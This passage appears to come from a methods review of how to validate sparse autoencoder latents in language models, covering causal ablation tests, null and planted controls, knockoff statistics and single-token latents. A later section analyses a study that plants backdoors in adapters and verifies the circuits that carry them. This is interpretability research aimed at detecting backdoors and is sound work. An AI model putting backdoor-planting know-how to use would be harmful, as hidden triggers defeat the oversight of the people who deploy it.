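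*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses both controls on SAEs for two small Pythia models. It labels each latent with the next token that is most over-represented when the latent fires, and calls the latent enriched if that token is more than four times as common as usual. For example, a latent might fire mostly just before "York". The causal test subtracts the latent's contribution and compares the increase in prediction loss before that token, $\Delta L_C$, with the increase everywhere else, $\Delta L_{\neg C}$:

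$$S=\frac{\Delta L_C-\Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}[\Delta L_C-\Delta L_{\neg C}]}$$

A latent passes if $S$ exceeds 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ is positive. The planted positives are gradient directions, along which moving the activation raises the token's score fastest.

| Model and layer | Enriched latents that pass | Matched controls that pass | Gradient directions that pass | Gradient directions that hurt other tokens more |
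|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 0% | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 2% | 7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 0% | 55% | 19% |

Of all 405 enriched latents with usable controls, 45% passed the causal test, compared with 0.5% of controls. Enrichment had rejected all 16 deliberately meaningless features, such as random directions. The paper's main argument is that rejecting such features doesn't validate the features that pass enrichment, since more than half of the enriched latents failed the causal test. The meaningless features were also easy to reject, because none scored above 1.2 against a threshold of 4.

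The causal test also needs validating, as the researchers note, because a latent may fail it either because the latent is idle or because the test is insensitive. In the two Pythia-160M settings, 90% of gradient directions passed, along with 40% of enriched latents and none of the controls. By the formula above, about 44% of the enriched latents there have the claimed effect. This estimate may be too low. Gradient directions should be about as easy to detect as any direction could be, so the test probably detects fewer than 90% of the latents that have the effect. The 90% may also be inflated because the researchers kept only the settings where the gradient control behaved well, judged by the same score.

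In Pythia-410M, the planted positives failed as controls. At layer 8, only 7% of them passed, but 42% of enriched latents did, so the 7% can't be the test's sensitivity to latents. One possible reason is that the activation often pointed away from the gradient direction, in which case removing its component along that direction would improve the model's prediction of the token instead of worsening it.

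The 0.5% figure for controls understates the false positive rate. Each enriched latent had three controls, and the figure counts a false positive only when at least two of the three passed. Using one control per latent gives 2%, close to the 2.5% expected by chance with a cutoff of 1.96. The controls also don't isolate the effect of the latent's direction. An enriched latent fires mainly before its own token, so subtracting almost any vector at those positions could damage the prediction there and nowhere else. The matched control latents fire equally often, but mostly at other positions. A stricter control would keep the enriched latent's firing pattern and subtract a vector of the same size in a random direction.

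The study also shows why the test should be settled before the first run. Before their first run with matched controls, the researchers recorded an analysis plan and promised to withdraw the claim if the interval for the difference included zero. In that run, 46% of enriched latents and 7% of controls passed. They then revised the definition of a concept, the form of the ablation, the matching of controls and several other details. The pass rate for enriched latents barely changed, but the rate for controls fell by a factor of 14. The claim holds either way, with an interval of 29 to 58 percentage points for the difference. But a false positive rate estimated from these controls would have depended heavily on choices made after the first result.

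Turning on the enriched latents where they are normally silent supported 65% of them, including 100 of the 222 that had failed under ablation. This test had no matched controls, so it can't show how many of those extra passes are false.

### Choosing candidates by association

Enrichment is one of many scores that researchers use to choose latents before intervening on them. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that such scores generally can't determine what an intervention will do. The twin variables in the compiled fraction program were a simple case, since they always fired together but only one affected the output. More generally, if an intervention moves the activation in a direction in which it never varied across the observed prompts, two models could agree on all of those prompts and still respond to the intervention in opposite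 ways. Without further assumptions, no score computed from those prompts can determine even the sign of the effect.

Guo and colleagues propose using gradients to estimate the effect of each specific edit, by attribution patching that keeps the sign Sarkar and Deka discarded. They compared this with a linear probe on four models with public SAEs. Among single-latent ablations that had any effect, gradients predicted the right sign 91 to 97% of the time, and the probe only 17 to 35%. The probe scored below chance partly because it uses only the last token, so it predicts no change for a latent that fires only elsewhere, and Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. Sets of up to ten latents chosen by gradient also had larger average effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients, in every combination of model and task.

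Gradients are only accurate for moderate changes. When Guo and colleagues steered latents at five times their maximum activation, most gradient-based predictions were off by more than half. Gradients also can't show whether a latent is necessary or sufficient, because they measure only first-order effects.

Association is still useful as a screen, because it can raise the share of causal features among the latents tested. If that share were 44%, as estimated above for enriched latents in Pythia-160M, 88% of the latents that passed the invented test with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate would be causal, instead of 16%. But the researcher has to estimate the share for the particular screen and the particular causal claim.

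### Limiting false discoveries with knockoffs

Screening thousands of latents will always turn up some that look related to a behaviour by luck. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls this with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives every latent a fake twin. The fakes have the same correlations with each other and with the real latents, but they contain no extra information about the label. A classifier then receives both sets, and each latent gets the score

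$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight on the real latent and $\tilde\beta_j$ is its weight on the fake. For a latent unrelated to the label, the real and fake versions are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents below $-t$ therefore estimates how many unrelated latents lie above $t$. The method picks the smallest $t$ for which

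$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j\le -t\}}{\max\big(1,\ \#\{j: W_j\ge t\}\big)}\le q$$

where $q$ is the false discovery rate, the share of selected latents that the researcher is willing to have wrong on average.

Enkhbayar applied this method to the 512 most active latents in an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film reviews labelled positive or negative. With $q$ at 10%, the method selected 129 latents. At most 11 latents can have scored equally far below zero, because a twelfth would have pushed the ratio above 10%.

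A false discovery rate is closer to what a researcher wants than a false positive rate, because it accounts for how many latents are idle. But the guarantee concerns association with a human label. The experiment didn't ablate anything, so a selected latent may have no effect on the model's output. The guarantee also requires the fakes to follow the true distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar approximates that distribution with a normal one, which fits poorly when a latent is zero on most inputs. Finally, the guarantee limits the average error over many repetitions, not the number of mistakes among these 129 latents.

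Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious correlations. The method doesn't support this, because it limits false selections but not the number of relevant latents it misses. A researcher could measure the misses by choosing some latents, generating artificial labels from them, and counting how many the method recovers. The same experiment would show whether the 10% limit holds for real SAE activations.

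### Single-token latents across 208 layers

Some latents fire on only one word, so it is easy to predict what ablating them should do. Ablating a latent that stands for "Manhattan", for example, should make the model less likely to produce "Manhattan". In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this test at nearly every layer of five models. They used two public SAE collections, GemmaScope and LlamaScope, and a set of community-trained BatchTopK SAEs.

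They looked for latents whose decoder direction lies much closer to one token's embedding than to any other. They then zeroed each latent wherever it fired and recorded the change in that token's logit, the raw score behind its probability. For each layer, they compared these changes with those from random latents of similar strength. After correction for 208 comparisons, the logit drop was significantly larger for the single-token latents in 178 layers.

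| Model | SAEs | Significant layers | Median logit change | Rank roughly kept at the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.002 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.005 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.006 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.003 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.027 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.374 | 98% |
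| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.003 | 96% |

Most of these effects are tiny. A logit change of −0.002 lowers a token's odds by about 0.2%, so "significant" means that a group of latents differs detectably from the controls, not that each latent is necessary for the model's output. In the Gemma models, the average logit drop grew with depth. With BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, for example, the average change went from −0.006 in the first quarter of layers to −0.182 in the last. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't follow this pattern, since its largest average drop (−1.83) came at layer 1.

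The last column of the table gives the share of latents whose token kept roughly its old rank when Cho and colleagues read a prediction directly from the ablated layer. They interpret the high LlamaScope figures as redundancy, with other latents making up for the loss. But at least 99.96% of the random controls kept their rank too, so this measure can't distinguish a latent with backups from one that does nothing. In the abstract, they also describe the contrast with LlamaScope as a difference on the same base model, but they report LlamaScope results only for Llama and DeepSeek models. The fair comparison is between GemmaScope and BatchTopK on the Gemma models. For 627 matched tokens on those models, BatchTopK latents had somewhat larger effects, and about the same share kept their rank.

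The choice of control changes the result considerably. Ablating the random controls had almost no effect in any model. Cho and colleagues matched these controls for average strength when active and measured them at the positions where the single-token latent fired. If a control was off at those positions, ablating it could not have changed anything, which may explain some of the near-zero results. They also ablated the latents whose directions were closest to the token's embedding without qualifying as single-token latents. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, about 70% of the 1.91 drop for single-token latents. Single-token latents still had significantly larger effects in eight of the nine layers tested this way.

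The study doesn't provide error rates for individual latents. Its correction limits the expected share of false results among the significant layers to 5%, or about nine of the 178, but doesn't limit the share of idle latents within a layer. The study also had no planted positives, so the 30 other layers could contain idle latents or effects too small to detect.

### A paired pass rule for whole circuits

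Masiak and colleagues judge each backdoor circuit in sparse adapters by a strict rule. A circuit passes only if ablating it eliminates the backdoor on all 1,000 test prompts and keeping only the circuit causes no detectable loss.

Seeing no failures in 1,000 prompts is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.3%. When Masiak and colleagues checked the circuits on 4,000 new prompts, ablating each circuit stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9% of the prompts, but for some circuits the backdoor still fired occasionally.

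For sufficiency, the limit is two standard errors. If keeping only the circuit makes the backdoor disappear on $b$ of $n$ prompts and newly appear on $c$, the net loss is $(b-c)/n$, and the circuit passes if

$$b-c\le 2\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

With 1,000 prompts and no new appearances, a circuit can lose at most three, or 0.3%, and still pass. With the 80 prompts used to narrow down candidates, it can also lose three, which is nearly 4%. Fewer prompts therefore make the test easier to pass, because a circuit fails only if the data reveal a loss. Setting a fixed limit on the loss, and using enough prompts to show that the true loss is below it, would avoid this.

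Trying many circuit sizes adds another source of error. Masiak and colleagues test progressively larger circuits on the same 1,000 prompts and report the first that passes, so a borderline circuit has several chances to pass by luck.

Their controls give some idea of the false positive rate. In an earlier version of the experiment, they drew 50 random sets of latents the same size as the circuits they had found, and 49 failed the test. One pass in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. Random sets are less informative for dense adapters, where every latent is active and the verified circuits usually contain more than half of them. Ablating a random set that large usually removed the backdoor too.

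The models with planted backdoors come closest to a real calibration. When training confined the backdoor to 8 of the 64 latents in each adapter, a median of 98% of the verified circuit lay inside the planted block, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. With a block of 2 latents per adapter, the median fell to 39%, even though ablating the block stopped the backdoor on every prompt. A circuit can therefore pass both tests when most of its latents are outside the block that the backdoor needs. Some of these latents may help when the rest of the adapter is off, and others may just have ranked highly. The test result applies to the circuit as a whole, and the error rate for individual latents remains unknown.

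These experiments also don't measure how often the rule rejects a correct circuit. The planted block failed the sufficiency test in 9 of 11 models, apparently because it contains latents that suppress the backdoor, so it can't serve as the positive control. A fair estimate would need a planted set without such latents.

### What has to match

Error rates from a testbed apply to another model only if the conditions that produce the errors are similar.

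| Condition | What a mismatch does | Possible check in the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | More overlap means that removing one latent disturbs others, which raises false positives | Compare the cosines between decoder directions |
| Redundancy | More backups lower the sensitivity of single-latent necessity tests | Ablate groups of latents and see whether the damage exceeds the sum of the separate effects |
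| Share of causal features | A smaller share makes more of the passes wrong, even if both error rates stay the same | Estimate it from the pass rate, if false positives are rare |
| SAE type and sparsity | Effects get larger or smaller, so the same pass mark gives different error rates | Train the same design at the same sparsity in the testbed |
| Ablation | Each replacement value has its own errors | Use the same one in both places |

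Sparsity can greatly change the measured effect of an ablation. At layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues found that ablating a single-token latent lowered its token's logit by 0.152 on average in a TopK SAE with 25 active latents, but by only 0.036 in one with 100. If the pass mark were set at 0.1 using the sparser SAE, the typical latent in the other would fail. In the JumpReLU SAEs they tried, the average drop stayed near 0.04 at every level of sparsity.

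Redundancy is the hardest condition to check, because there are too many groups of latents to ablate them all. Masiak and colleagues plant a behaviour in the ordinary model itself, which keeps much of the model's superposition and leaves fewer conditions to match. But a backdoor with a fixed trigger may be simpler than the behaviour a researcher wants to explain, and training may give it more or fewer backups. Calibrating on several testbeds with different amounts of redundancy would at least give a range of sensitivities, which is safer to apply to an ordinary model than a single figure.
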